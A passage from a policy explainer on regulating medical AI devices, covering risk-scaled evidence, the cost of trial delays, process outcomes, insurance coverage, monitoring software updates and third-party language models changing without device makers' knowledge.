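The FDA, the Chamber and the hospitals favour **evidence scaled to risk**. Testing a bone-measurement tool as thoroughly as one that orders stroke treatment would be wasteful. Almost everyone can agree with this principle while the evidence required at each level of risk remains unspecified. Covington notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence the agency would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

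### Where they disagree

**Delaying a useful product can harm patients**, as Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who founded GigHz, points out. Suppose a trial delays a product by three years and 100,000 patients a year would have used it. The delay leads to 300 deaths if the product would have prevented one death per 1,000 patients, but prevents 300 if the product would have caused one. People who expect most products to help will therefore see trials as harmful, while those who have watched promising products fail will see them as protection.

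That calculation leaves out what happens after the third year. Without a trial, hospitals might use a harmful or useless product for a decade because nobody can tell. A stepped-wedge rollout would also avoid much of the delay.

The groups also disagree about whether **process outcomes** are enough. Faster stroke treatment is good evidence of benefit, because earlier trials showed that patients do better when doctors remove the clot sooner. Finding more small polyps, many of them harmless, is weaker evidence. A regulator could ask companies to cite the trials linking their process outcome to patients' health, and require companies that can't to run a trial that measures patients' health directly.

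Insurance coverage is also disputed. Abulibdeh and colleagues complain that insurers cover FDA-cleared devices whether or not they improve health, so companies gain nothing by running a trial. AdvaMed (2026) complains of the opposite problem, that outdated Medicare rules keep patients from getting AI products. Tying payment to evidence of benefit could satisfy both, and Cassidy's payment scheme would be an obvious place to try it.

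Small companies would still struggle. Of the 740 companies in GigHz's count, 502 had only one authorised device, and few of them could fund a trial of 24,000 people. Hospitals also bear some of the cost of monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working, but that this doesn't always happen. If neither companies nor hospitals pay for outcome trials, the trials won't take place unless public funders or insurers pay for them.

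Software updates are the best argument for monitoring, because a version may go out of use before its trial ends. They are also a reason to distrust monitoring that measures only accuracy. If a new version is just as accurate but gives more persuasive explanations, doctors may accept more of its errors, and a benchmark would not show the change.

When a product is built on another company's language model, that company can change the model without the device maker's knowledge. The FDA asks whether contracts or technical controls could prevent this, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models. Innolitics proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests every night. That would probably catch a large change, but someone would still have to decide whether earlier trial results applied to the changed product.
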